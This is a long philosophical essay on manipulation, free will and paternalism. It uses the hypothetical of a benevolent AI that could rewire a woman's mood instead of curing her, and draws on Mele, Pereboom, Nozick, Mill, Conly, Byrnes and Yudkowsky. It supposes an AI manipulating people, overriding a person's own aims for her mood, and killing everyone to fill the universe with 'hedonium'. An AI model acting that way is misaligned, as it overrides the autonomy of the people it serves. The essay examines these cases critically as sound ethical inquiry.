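McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, defines determinism as the view that all the facts at some time in the remote past, together with the laws of nature, entail every later fact. If determinism is true, someone who knew enough about the world a million years ago could have worked out that Joan would be at 4 today. McKenna uses "free will" to mean the control people need over their conduct to deserve praise or blame. Compatibilists think people can have this control in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists think they can't.

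One argument for incompatibilism is that a free person must be able to do otherwise, and that nobody in a deterministic world can, since nobody can change the distant past or the laws of nature. Compatibilists used to reply that "she could have done otherwise" only means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to, which can be true even if determinism is. But a woman whose phobia makes her unable to choose a red sweet would still pick one up if she chose it. This definition therefore implies that she can pick one up, when she plainly can't. An AI could trap Joan in the same way, by leaving every door in her house unlocked but making her unable to choose to leave.

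Frankfurt's story about Black persuaded many philosophers on both sides to drop this argument and ask whether a person is the *source* of what she does. Incompatibilists say she isn't if causes from before her birth made her every act inevitable. Compatibilists say she is, provided the act comes from her own values and thinking. McKenna believes that for philosophers who see the matter this way, the dispute is now largely about manipulators. If someone secretly designed a person's values and thinking, is she still the source of her acts? And if she isn't, how do the rest of us differ from her?

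### A goddess and an embryo

In Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out what any embryo would grow up to do. She assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) atom by atom inside a woman. It becomes Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man who thinks carefully before he acts. Thirty years later, without any further intervention from Diana, he judges that a certain act is best and performs it, which brings about the event she wanted.

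Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, sets out Mele's argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie isn't free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

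Mele doesn't accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise. Fischer thinks Diana gives us no strong reason to believe that premise. He begins with a couple whose contraception fails. Their son Ernie grows up and performs the same act at thirty. Fischer is inclined to call him responsible, and the failed contraception has no bearing on that. In successive versions of the story, the couple want a baby, want a particular kind of baby, and choose the moment of conception because they believe it will lead their son to perform this very act. None of these changes seems to make the grown man less responsible, and neither does replacing the couple with Diana. In another version, a robot at a fertility clinic implants the zygote if a random-number generator comes up 1. Fischer replaces the robot with Diana, changing nothing else, and again sees no difference in Ernie's responsibility.

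A reader who starts with Diana's case will tend to conclude that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible, while one who starts with John and Mary's will tend to conclude that even Ernie is responsible. Fischer calls this a stalemate because there is no independent reason to start with either case. His examples make it hard to believe that someone's intention from thirty years earlier could undermine a man's reasoning. But they concern Ernie's responsibility, and Diana might still have done something objectionable by making a person as a tool for her own purposes.

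The argument also leaves unclear why Ernie is supposed to be unfree. *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) considers four readings of it and rejects them all. If Ernie is unfree because earlier causes determined his actions, Diana is irrelevant, and the first premise assumes what the argument was meant to prove. If he is unfree because somebody manipulated him, he differs from ordinary people in that respect, so the second premise looks false.

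Mickelson (2015), in *The Zygote Argument is invalid*, points to another gap. Even if everyone in a deterministic world is unfree, determinism may not be the reason. Perhaps they are unfree because nobody creates herself, so everyone's starting character depends on luck, whether or not determinism is true. Mele changed the conclusion of his argument after hearing Mickelson's comments. If luck is the reason, Joan had no freedom for the AI to take. That would hardly comfort her, though, because she could still tell a cure from a brain operation and prefer the cure.

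### Professor Plum and Ms White

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, in its 2001 version, moves from extreme manipulation to ordinary life in small steps. In each case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He also meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have set for acting freely: he has no irresistible desire, acts in character, approves of his own motives, responds to reasons, and can restrain himself on moral grounds.

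1. Neuroscientists created Plum and produce his every mental state, moment by moment, with something like radio.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but can't control him directly.
3. Strict training at home and in his community gave Plum the same character when he was too young to resist.
4. Determinism is true, and Plum had a normal upbringing.

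Pereboom expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

McKenna starts with the last case in the series and works backwards. The ordinary Plum can feel remorse and pride, resent an insult and be grateful for a kindness. A reader who is undecided about free will should say it is an open question whether he is responsible for the murder. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it is also an open question whether the radio-controlled Plum is responsible. McKenna claims only that it isn't clear this Plum is unfree, not that he is free, but that is enough to block the argument.

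Pereboom answers that a clear case ought to settle an unclear one, and that the first case is clear. McKenna concedes that the first case should make an undecided person somewhat more confident that determinism rules out freedom, but he thinks other cases count against that conclusion. People change profoundly after religious conversions, accidents and the births of their children, often without any chance to accept or reject the change, and hardly anyone thinks they stop being responsible. He describes Ann, who as a child watched a parent suffer through chemotherapy when the treatment was still barbaric. She grew up determined not to waste her life, and she regards that experience as a source of her freedom. Pereboom admits that cases like Ann's count against his view.

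McKenna says that Ann's case is a real-life manipulation case, except that no one brought it about in order to shape her. The question in Joan's case is whether that exception matters. Suppose Ann found out that an AI had chosen the hospital, the ward and the visiting hours so that she would see exactly enough to learn the lesson. Her values would be the same, and she might still be glad to have them. But she could now ask what gave anyone the right to do this, a question that would not apply if a disease had changed her without anyone planning it.

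The other way to resist Pereboom is to find a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. McKenna warns compatibilists against relying on this, since an incompatibilist can usually revise the story to remove the difference. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) nevertheless takes this approach to the radio case. As its title indicates, it holds that the manipulation undermines Plum's intentional agency as well as his freedom. If Plum isn't really acting at all, we can learn little from his case about people who are.

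More often, philosophers look for the difference in the person's history. Mele compares two killers, Chuck and Sally, who have similar values when they kill. Sally was a sweet woman until manipulators gave her those values in the middle of her life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains that philosophers who blame Chuck and excuse Sally often say the manipulators bypassed her capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her own values. Fischer and Mark Ravizza similarly require that the mechanism behind an act be both the person's *own* and responsive to reasons.

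These replies have different consequences for Joan. If McKenna is right, she may be a free agent even after the rewiring. If she wakes up cheerful and gives a neighbour half her savings, she may deserve full credit for it. But this is a judgement about her later actions. If she committed a theft in her new good mood, a court could convict both her and whoever had altered her brain. So in all four cases McKenna's reply weakens one complaint against the AI, that it left Joan unfree, but it doesn't show that the AI treated her acceptably in any of them.

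The reply from history gives much the same results for the four cases as the bypassing account of manipulation. It counts against the rewiring and partly against the tailored message, but not against the honest argument. The better world leaves Joan's values alone, or changes them only in the way that health and money might change anyone's.

But this reply applies only to people who already have values to bypass, and Ernie had none when Diana made him. An AI with the goal of making people cheerful could instead pick embryos with sunny temperaments and design the nurseries, without ever bypassing anyone's judgement. Anyone who objects to this has to say that a designer's intention matters even when there was no earlier self to override. A compatibilist can take that position by accepting that Ernie is unfree and saying that Diana's successful plan separates him from the rest of us. But Fischer's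 series of couples and robots makes it hard to believe that her plan makes this difference.

### Choosing the circumstances

An older version of the problem comes from Catholic theology. In the late sixteenth century, the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina proposed that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and can use this knowledge to decide which situations to create. Later theologians, including Francisco Suárez, used this idea to explain how grace (God's help towards salvation) could be sure to work and still leave people free. God gives grace to a person in circumstances he has chosen because he knows she will freely accept it. An AI that chooses words because it knows they will work does something similar.

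The philosopher Dean Zimmerman objects that such knowledge would give God too much control over people. Suppose the AI can offer Joan the cure in 100 settings that differ only in trivial details, such as the weather and the colour of the cup, and in each there is an independent 5% chance that she would say yes. The chance that she would accept in at least one is 99.4%, the same as with a hundred repeated offers, but an AI with Molina's kind of knowledge needs to make only one offer. It consults the list of her answers and picks a setting in which she would accept, avoiding the roughly 95 in which she would refuse. Although nothing causes her answer, the AI can get a yes by choosing the setting, and an enemy with the same list could keep her ill by choosing one in which she would refuse.

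Molina's defenders can say that the list depends on Joan, since it records what *she* would do. That is a fair reply to the charge that God causes her choice, but a weaker reply to the charge of control, because a man who steals a woman's diary and uses it to steer her also relies on facts about what she is like. The defenders could add that everyone sometimes picks the circumstances in which other people choose. A girl who wants money waits until her father's team has won before she asks him, and nobody thinks he has lost his free will.

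The difference between the girl and the AI may be how much Joan's answer depends on the setting. If Joan would accept the cure in 98 settings out of 100, the AI's choice of cup hardly matters, and her answer reflects something settled in her. If she would accept in only three, her answer reflects the AI's choice. By this standard, the AI does nothing wrong in making the honest argument if she would find it convincing in the kitchen or on a train, rested or tired, because the AI has then contributed little besides the argument.

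The theological version also reveals a weakness in the AI's defence. Molina believed that free choices have no determining causes, and the planner seems to threaten Joan's freedom even if he was right. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* similarly observes that stories like Sally's are just as troubling in a world without determinism. So it isn't enough for the defender to say that every choice has causes anyway, because people who worry about planners may be worried about something other than causes.

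### Whose will did it come from?

Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that the worry rests on a false picture of the mind. In this picture, each person contains a self whose wants have no causes, and people trace events back to the self that started them. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the act back to Bob and say that he manipulated Ahmed. If Bob brainwashes Ahmed into wanting to rob a bank, they also hold Bob responsible for the robbery.

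According to Byrnes, no such self exists, and noticing the causes of one's own wants can be unsettling even when nobody planned them. He mentions feeling somewhat "puppeteered" by the hormone that an empty stomach releases. He adds that whether people call an influence counsel or manipulation depends partly on whether it seems good or bad to them. A capable enough AI would have little use for such distinctions. It might come to see people much as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks, and not consider letting them express themselves.

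This would explain why planners bother us and genes don't. Genes have no self, so when we look for the origin of Joan's choice, we pass over them and stop at Joan. When an AI is also involved, we can stop at the AI instead. If that is the whole explanation, the objection to a planner comes from a mistaken theory, and people ought to drop it.

Several commenters thought that Byrnes was conceding too much. One argued that "wanting" doesn't need an uncaused self, because control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, already provides a sound definition without one. A system controls for something if it pushes the gap between the current state and a target towards zero. Finding out what caused the system to have that target doesn't show that it has no target. Byrnes replied that the everyday idea of wanting can be incoherent even if a similar, well-defined idea captures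 much of it, and that arguing over which one people "really" meant is pointless.

Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will. One agent tells another something false or incomplete, the second acts on the resulting belief, and events go the way the first wanted. A third argued that a usable idea of non-manipulation must exist, even if nobody has written it down, because intelligent minds solve big problems by dividing them into smaller ones and could not function if the parts working on one problem kept overwriting the goals of the others. Byrnes doubted that human minds have such separate parts. When someone is working out how to dry a wet sweater, he said, her wish to look nice that evening stays at the back of her mind and stops her from putting the sweater in a dryer that would ruin it.

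The suggestion from control theory helps most with Joan. Genes and bad luck affect her mood, but they don't adjust to counteract her efforts to change it. If she was born gloomy and cheers up by swimming every morning, her genes won't cancel the improvement. An AI with a target of 8 would counteract anything that moved her mood away from 8. Suppose Joan decides that she treated her sister badly and ought to feel sad about it for a while. The AI will act to remove the sadness. Joan and the AI then have different targets for the same mood, and the stronger of the two will always win. This difference between a planner and blind causes would exist even if every event in Joan's and the AI's histories had a cause.

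The original defence of the AI was also wrong to count upbringing as luck, because parents deliberately shape their children. A father who wants a studious daughter, and corrects her whenever she starts to daydream, is a planner too, though a weak one who gets tired, changes his mind and eventually lets her leave home.

However, the test can fail when the AI changes what a person wants. If the AI rewires Joan so that she no longer wants to feel sad about her sister, her aim and the AI's agree, so there is no conflict to detect. To find the conflict, we have to look at what she wanted before the AI changed her. We can't do this for someone like Ernie, whom the AI designed from the embryo onwards, because he had no aims before the AI's influence.

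### What people say about planners

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether ordinary people think a planner matters. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, gave 240 people a story about Bill, who calmly decides to kill Mrs White, does it, and wholeheartedly approves. Half read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination who hated Mrs White, had taken Bill from an orphanage and secretly raised him to want her dead. The other half read that Dr Z had planned to do this, but another family adopted Bill first, and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the first group, 36% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91% in the second.

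To find out what people were reacting to, Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on false or incomplete information, and whether the killing reflected the person he was deep down. Answers to these questions accounted for 82% of Dr Z's effect on judgements about free will, and the rest was not statistically significant. People seem to have objected more to the damage they thought Dr Z had done to Bill's mind than to the fact that somebody had planned it. They added much of this damage to the story themselves. It didn't mention any lies, but on average 63% of the people who read about the indoctrination agreed with statements that Bill was misinformed or ignorant.

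The statistics can't rule out that the reasoning went the other way, with people first deciding that Bill is unfree and then looking for something wrong with him. Björnsson also notes in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that others had criticized Sripada's earlier use of the same kind of statistical model as flawed.

Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, tried to keep the pressure on the wrongdoers the same and vary only what the planner intended. In their first study, 78 people read about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry workers then raid a village for food and kill innocent people. In one version the government planned the raid, and in the other it caused the shortage by mistake. The workers never hear of any plan. People blamed the workers less when the government had planned the raid (an average rating of 4.35) than when the shortage was an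 accident (5.32).

A second study, with 334 people, compared two stories that were even more alike. In both, the government planned a raid on a village called Shaki. The workers raided Shaki in one story and Nobi, a village on the other side of the country, in the other. People blamed the workers slightly less for raiding Shaki (3.89) than for raiding Nobi (4.27). In a third study, 123 people were more inclined to say that the government had made the workers attack if it had intended the attack, and this partly explained why they blamed the workers less. Phillips and Shaw also used three other stories, and concluded that people weren't just moving blame from the workers to the government or imagining that a planned shortage was harder to bear.

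*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2016) reports seven experiments. The first confirmed that people hold a manipulated person less responsible, and the others tried to isolate the reason. Judgments of responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the person's own mental states, which fits the common view that rewiring Joan is worse than arguing with her. In *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, Cova concludes that people's intuitions about stories like Ernie's don't support the zygote argument.

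The experiments suggest that people care a lot about what a planner does to someone's mind and a little about the plan itself. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different stories and different questions. The first concern is easy to defend, but the second is harder, because the workers knew nothing about Shaki's place in the plan and it is hard to see how their guilt could depend on it. Perhaps people correctly noticed that the government controlled the workers. Or perhaps a plan that comes true makes the planner look like more of a cause than it was, which is roughly what Byrnes would predict. Surveys can't settle which explanation is right, since they measure what people think and not whether they are right, but they can show that not everyone shares a philosopher's reaction.

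These studies were also about terrible acts. Sripada asked about Bill's freedom and responsibility, but not whether Dr Z had wronged him. People might answer that question very differently if the plan were kind. Suppose Dr Z had adored Mrs White, and had taken Bill from the orphanage and scripted his whole childhood so that he would grow up to be good to her. The method would be the same, but many people would see Dr Z as an eccentric foster father.

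## If people end up happy and approve, is anything wrong?

If a kind Dr Z could be seen as an eccentric foster father, Joan's AI may be even less blameworthy, since it wants only her happiness and never fails. The morning after the rewiring, Joan will say that she has never felt better and is glad it happened. For some philosophers, that would be enough to show that the AI did not wrong her. They could accept line 5 of the argument, that guaranteed help is mind control, but deny that it wrongs anyone.

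### Only happiness counts

This position needs two claims. Hedonists believe that how good a life is for the person living it depends only on its pleasures and pains. Classical utilitarians add that an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness overall as anything else the agent could have done. Hedonism alone wouldn't excuse the AI, because someone might think that only pleasure is good for Joan and still believe she has a right to keep her brain as it is.

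Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how something could be good or bad *for Joan* if it never affects what she experiences. But people don't apply this principle consistently. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, remarks that people without philosophical training answer questions about it confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about someone who is insulted behind their back and never finds out.

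For a utilitarian of this kind, rewiring Joan is as good as curing her, since she ends at 8 either way. If the rewiring worked tonight and the cure took a year, the rewiring would be better. Rewiring might have other bad effects, since her untreated illness could shorten her life and her creditors could go unpaid, but an all-powerful AI could prevent both and still leave her ill and delighted about it. An AI acting on this view would also have no reason to stop at 8, or to keep Joan alive. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* mentions an AI that kills everyone and fills the universe with "hedonium", imaginary matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes grants that pleasure without limit isn't the worst possible future, but thinks we should aim higher.

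Utilitarians can explain why the rewiring horrifies people even if nothing is wrong with it. People who tried to rewire others would make mistakes and lie about their motives, so a strong aversion to mind control probably makes the world happier than judging each case on its merits. The aversion persists even when people are told to assume that the AI is kind and never errs, much as people flinch at a photograph of a spider. This may be true, but almost any moral belief has a similar explanation, so it would be better to test hedonism on a case that doesn't involve error or abuse.

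### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You could choose your experiences from a large library. You would then float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and you have to decide whether to enter one for the rest of your life.

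If only pleasure mattered, you should enter Nozick's experience machine. Nozick thought most of us wouldn't, because we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had spent years in the machine's tank was brave or kind. Some people also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

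He then imagined machines that would supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wished to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us." Joan's AI could do what all of these machines do.

In 1989 Nozick added an argument about timing. Suppose one person's happiness rises steadily from 4 to 8 over sixty years, and another's falls from 8 to 4. Both average 6, but most people would prefer the rising life, and Nozick thought they would give up some happiness to have it. This suggests that people care about more than total happiness. It isn't an objection to the rewiring in particular, because an AI could easily arrange a rising life.

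He also described an artist whose critics and friends only pretend to admire his work, whose wife is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him. The artist never finds out and enjoys himself enormously. Few parents would wish this life on a child. The artist takes pleasure in thinking that his family loves him, but he wants their love rather than the belief that he has it.

The rewired Joan still lives in the same town and knows that she is ill and in debt. Nobody has deceived her or put her in a tank, but her feelings no longer fit her circumstances. Nozick concluded that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", and the AI has made Joan happy without giving her that life or self.

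### Would people plug in?

For decades, philosophers treated the experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism. Then several of them asked non-philosophers about it and found that the answers depend a lot on how the scenario is described.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in 2010. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told some people that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were millionaires in Monaco.

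Weijers surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students. He gave 79 of them Nozick's story and 77 a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that he had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. The students had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

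Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a modified story in which Boris's best experiences were split evenly between the machine and reality, and he would be equally happy whichever he chose. Hindriks and Douven (2018), cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, compared a machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without changing what they perceive.

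| Researchers | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave it for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave it for wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Nozick's machine, or ordinary life | 16% |
| Weijers | Machine or reality for Boris, who is much happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Machine or reality for Boris, who is equally happy in both | 10% |
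| Hindriks and Douven | Machine, or ordinary life | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill, or ordinary life | 53% |

De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People want to stay in reality if they already live there, or in a machine if they imagine they have always lived in one. When he added that life outside the machine would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% preferred to stay in it. He defends the same explanation, along with risk aversion, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

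The prison result is weak evidence for this, though. Only 24 people answered that version, and someone who values reality highly might still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that just 13% chose reality but doesn't mention that the reality was a prison. Leaving De Brigard's machine also means losing everyone you have known, so staying for the sake of friends isn't irrational.

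Weijers offers a better estimate of how much status quo bias matters. In an earlier survey, he compared two stories about a stranger, one of them designed to remove the bias by having the stranger spend half his life in the machine and half outside it. In that version 60% recommended the machine, compared with 48% in the other, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Since 84% rejected Nozick's own machine, a 12-point gap suggests that the bias might account for about one refusal in seven. The true figure could be higher, because choosing for a stranger probably already weakens the bias.

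Other refusals came from people who didn't accept the terms of the story. About a third of the students who rejected Nozick's machine had worries that he had ruled out, such as that it might break down. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence against the idea that philosophical training protects people from such biases. In his study, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread the story or added to it in some way, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

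The two stories about Boris are the most useful for thinking about Joan. People split almost evenly between the machine and reality when the machine would make Boris much happier, but nine in ten choose reality when it would make him no happier. Rowland infers that many people value reality for its own sake but value pleasure more.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist should. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. Even if all eight who chose the machine were hedonists picking at random, only about eight others would have picked reality the same way, so about 65 of the 81 participants really preferred it. A stronger objection is that choosing reality in this story means giving up no pleasure.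 Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality, in case she is wrong. Rowland's result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

Some weight is enough to settle Joan's case, because the AI can raise her to 8 either by curing her or by rewiring her. She faces the same choice as in Rowland's story, and almost everybody would choose the cure.

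The pill complicates this a little. A slim majority said they would take it, and it resembles the rewiring more than the tank does, since it leaves people in the real world with feelings that don't match it. But these people were deciding for themselves, and a woman who would happily take the pill might be furious if someone slipped it into her tea. None of these surveys measured how people feel about being given the pill without their consent. Weijers's students read that someone had been moving Boris in and out of a machine all his life without telling him, but they were asked only to advise Boris on where to live.

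### The AI's own reason not to rewire anyone

Living by her own judgement, in touch with the facts, may be part of what makes Joan's life good for her. John Stuart Mill thought something like this. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called individuality one of the elements of well-being. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people in modern societies can't live well without autonomy, which requires independence from manipulation as well as decent options. If they are right, the rewiring and the cure both give Joan 8 points of happiness, but only the rewiring damages something else that is good for her.

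An AI that wanted what was best for Joan would then cure her without anyone having to forbid the rewiring. An AI that thought the two options equally good would be like a grandfather who feeds a child on sweets because he loves to see her smile. He is fond of her but has too narrow an idea of what is good for her. The argument about mind control is meant to be about a benevolent AI, and an AI that is as willing to rewire people as to cure them may not be benevolent enough to qualify.

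This reply works only if autonomy is valuable whether or not Joan wants it. If reality is good for her merely because she wants it, the AI can rewire her to stop wanting it, and then she is missing nothing. Nozick saw this problem and insisted that a connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. Anyone who agrees has to say that the minority who would gladly enter the machine are mistaken about their own good.

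A hedonist might also propose that the AI give Joan the *feeling* of running her own life. She could agonise over decisions and take pride in them while the AI made every one. But if autonomy is part of a good life, feeling autonomous is not enough, just as it is not enough for the artist to believe his wife is faithful. Nozick said that part of what we want is "our actually (and freely) choosing, not merely the appearance of that."

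The surveys suggest that many people are less particular about this. In his earlier survey, Weijers wrote that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% recommended it for the stranger. In the later one, he wrote that they only felt as though they did, and 55% still recommended it. With 124 people in one group and 77 in the other, that difference could easily be chance. Perhaps the students didn't care whether the decisions were genuine, or perhaps they skimmed over that clause in a long story.

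This reply is limited because it makes autonomy one good among others. If the AI could raise Joan's happiness to 8 by improving her life but to 10 by rewiring her, the extra happiness might outweigh the lost autonomy, and half of Weijers's students might tell her to accept. Many people would say the decision is still hers, even if the AI has weighed happiness against autonomy correctly. Their claim is about who may decide, which is the question in the old dispute over paternalism.

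### Mill and Conly on paternalism

Mill held that society may use force against a sane adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good isn't a sufficient reason to compel him, though people may argue or plead with him.

One of his arguments is that each person cares most about his own welfare and knows far more about it than officials do, so officials who interfere usually get it wrong. This is a good argument against interference by officials, but it doesn't apply to an AI that knows Joan better than she knows herself and makes no mistakes.

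Mill gives another reason to object, even if people end up happy and approve. He thought that people develop their judgement by using it, and that someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's talent for imitation. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought it would be a great loss to exchange actual men and women for them. If an AI made perfect decisions for Joan, her life would go well, but she would get little practice in using her own judgement.

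Mill allowed some interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, as there always is for Joan's AI, we should warn him and let him decide.

Sarah Conly defends the opposite view in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She cites psychological research showing that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends. They want long lives but smoke, or want a comfortable old age but don't save. Warnings often fail because the same biases affect how people react to them. Conly therefore supports laws that stop people from defeating their own long-term goals, including a ban on cigarettes, if the laws work and their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. She doesn't consider this disrespectful, because she thinks respecting people doesn't require overestimating them.

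Suppose Joan wants above all to see her grandchildren grow up, but puts off her treatment every week because she is afraid of needles. Mill would let the AI reason with her, while Conly could let it treat her anyway. If Joan refused treatment because her religion forbade it, Conly's main argument wouldn't apply, because her refusal would express one of her ends rather than a mistake about how to reach them.

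Even Conly's paternalism gives little support to the rewiring. Joan wants to be well and out of debt, but the rewiring leaves her ill and in debt and only removes her dissatisfaction. Conly also defends coercion as a remedy for when gentler methods fail, but this AI's gentler methods always work.

### Agreeing beforehand

Mill and Conly disagree about interference without consent, so the AI might avoid their dispute by getting Joan to agree. Her endorsement, meaning her approval of what the AI does to her, could come before or after the influence, or it could be the approval she would give under ideal conditions.

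A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that, in many cases, influence that would otherwise count as manipulation is guidance, therapy or life coaching if the person agreed to it beforehand. Someone who asks a hypnotist to put her off cigarettes, for example, has no complaint when the smell begins to disgust her.

Another commenter replied that many people, even outside cults, agree to therapy or coaching and later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them. He thinks a client who consents is predicting, from what she knows of the coach's character and skill, that she will later find the changes beneficial, and that she hasn't agreed in advance to regard whatever the coach does as help.

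So it matters what Joan has agreed to. If she tells the AI to make her happy by any means, she has agreed to the rewiring only in the sense that a patient who says "make me well" has agreed to an amputation. The AI could instead describe each method and let her pick. She still couldn't refuse to become happy, but she would have consented to a specific method.

It also matters whether the AI is changing her beliefs or her desires. A third commenter proposed that an AI need only be honest when it corrects his predictions about the results of his actions, but must ask before it changes what he wants. He enjoys burgers more than salads and would probably agree to let an AI reverse this, but he would want to be asked.

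The rule is sensible, but it is hard to give informed consent to a change in your own desires. The AI can tell Joan that after the rewiring she won't mind being ill. She may understand every word and still be unable to imagine not minding, because she minds very much now. If the rewiring also takes away any wish to reverse it, she has to get the decision right the first time. Mill argued that a person could not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all further use of it. Much the same objection would apply to permanently rewiring everything Joan wanted, even if she consented freely.

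If the AI offered Joan a month's trial of the rewiring, she would choose to continue at the end, but that choice would be an effect of the rewiring. In a fairer trial, the AI would restore her old brain before asking whether she wanted to continue.

### Approving afterwards

Later approval is worth very little when the influence guarantees it. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy about the brainwashing in hindsight, so we should judge an influence in advance.

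Joan's approval is evidence that a change was good for her only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose we are 50% sure that a change was good for her, and then we learn that she approves of it. If the AI cured her, she might have a 95% chance of approving if the cure had been good for her and a 5% chance if it had not, so her approval should make us 95% sure. But the AI can rewire her to approve of anything. She would be just as certain to approve if it had made her content to live in a cupboard, so her approval should leave us only 50% sure.

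This doesn't mean people can never approve of what changed them. Ann is glad to have the values she gained from her parent's chemotherapy, and she doesn't seem confused. Parents also say they are glad they had children, even though having children is what changed their minds.

To tell these cases apart, one of the commenters borrows an idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen and calls a change of mind "legitimate" if the earlier self would defer to the later one. A chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but she would gladly copy it if she were playing the same game. People often defer to their own future opinions in the same way, because they expect to know better later. They make exceptions for opinions they will hold when drunk or after someone has systematically deceived them. Many people avoid heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they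 don't trust the judgement they would have after taking it.

By this test, Joan's later approval counts only if she would have trusted it beforehand. She would probably trust a Joan who had recovered from her illness or thought hard about her sister, but probably not one whom the AI had adjusted in her sleep. Byrnes preferred "legitimate" to "not manipulating", but he thought the word described a complicated mixture of human wishes and didn't define anything exactly. The test also relies on the earlier Joan's judgement, so an AI that had been working on her for years could make her trust the wrong later self.

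### What she would approve of on reflection

The AI could instead go by what Joan would say if she knew everything relevant and had thought it through. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something similar for humanity as a whole. A superintelligent AI should act on what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be and had grown up further together, at least where those wishes agreed. He illustrated the basic idea with someone who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense that person wants box B, and a helper who knew where the diamond was could give them that box.

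Several people in the discussion of Byrnes's post thought this would separate help from manipulation if there is such a thing as a person's extrapolated wish, but some doubted that there is. One said that people's desires contradict each other and may have no coherent extrapolation. Byrnes wondered whether a person given unlimited time to reflect would go mad.

The order of your experiences could also decide what you end up caring about. A commenter imagined an AI with a long list of experiences that would change how much you care about cats compared with dogs. Suppose you start neutral, and the first experience shifts you by 1/2 point, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, each in whichever direction the AI chooses. If the first favours cats, all the later ones together can move you back by at most 1/2, so you will never end up favouring dogs. Whoever chooses the first experience therefore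 chooses which side you end up on, even though you learn something new at every stage.

The same commenter described a remedy, which he believed came from ARC Theory, a group working on AI alignment. The AI would consider everything it might do, imagine the future selves that would result, and act only if those selves *taken together* approved. This is a clever answer to the problem of later approval. If the AI is deciding whether to rewire Joan, the rewired Joan gets a say, but so do the Joans it could have cured, argued with or left alone, and they would probably outvote her.

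The result of this vote depends on how the possible Joans are counted. There are thousands of ways to rewire Joan and perhaps only a few ways to leave her alone, so if every possible action produces one voter, the rewired Joans win easily. The commenter acknowledged that the proposal needs a reasonable weighting of actions and a reasonable way of combining the votes. But if no weights are correct, the AI would have to choose them, and Joan's "own" considered wish would depend partly on that choice. Yudkowsky's proposal gives her even less influence, because it extrapolates the wishes of humanity, and Joan may disagree with humanity about religion, for example.

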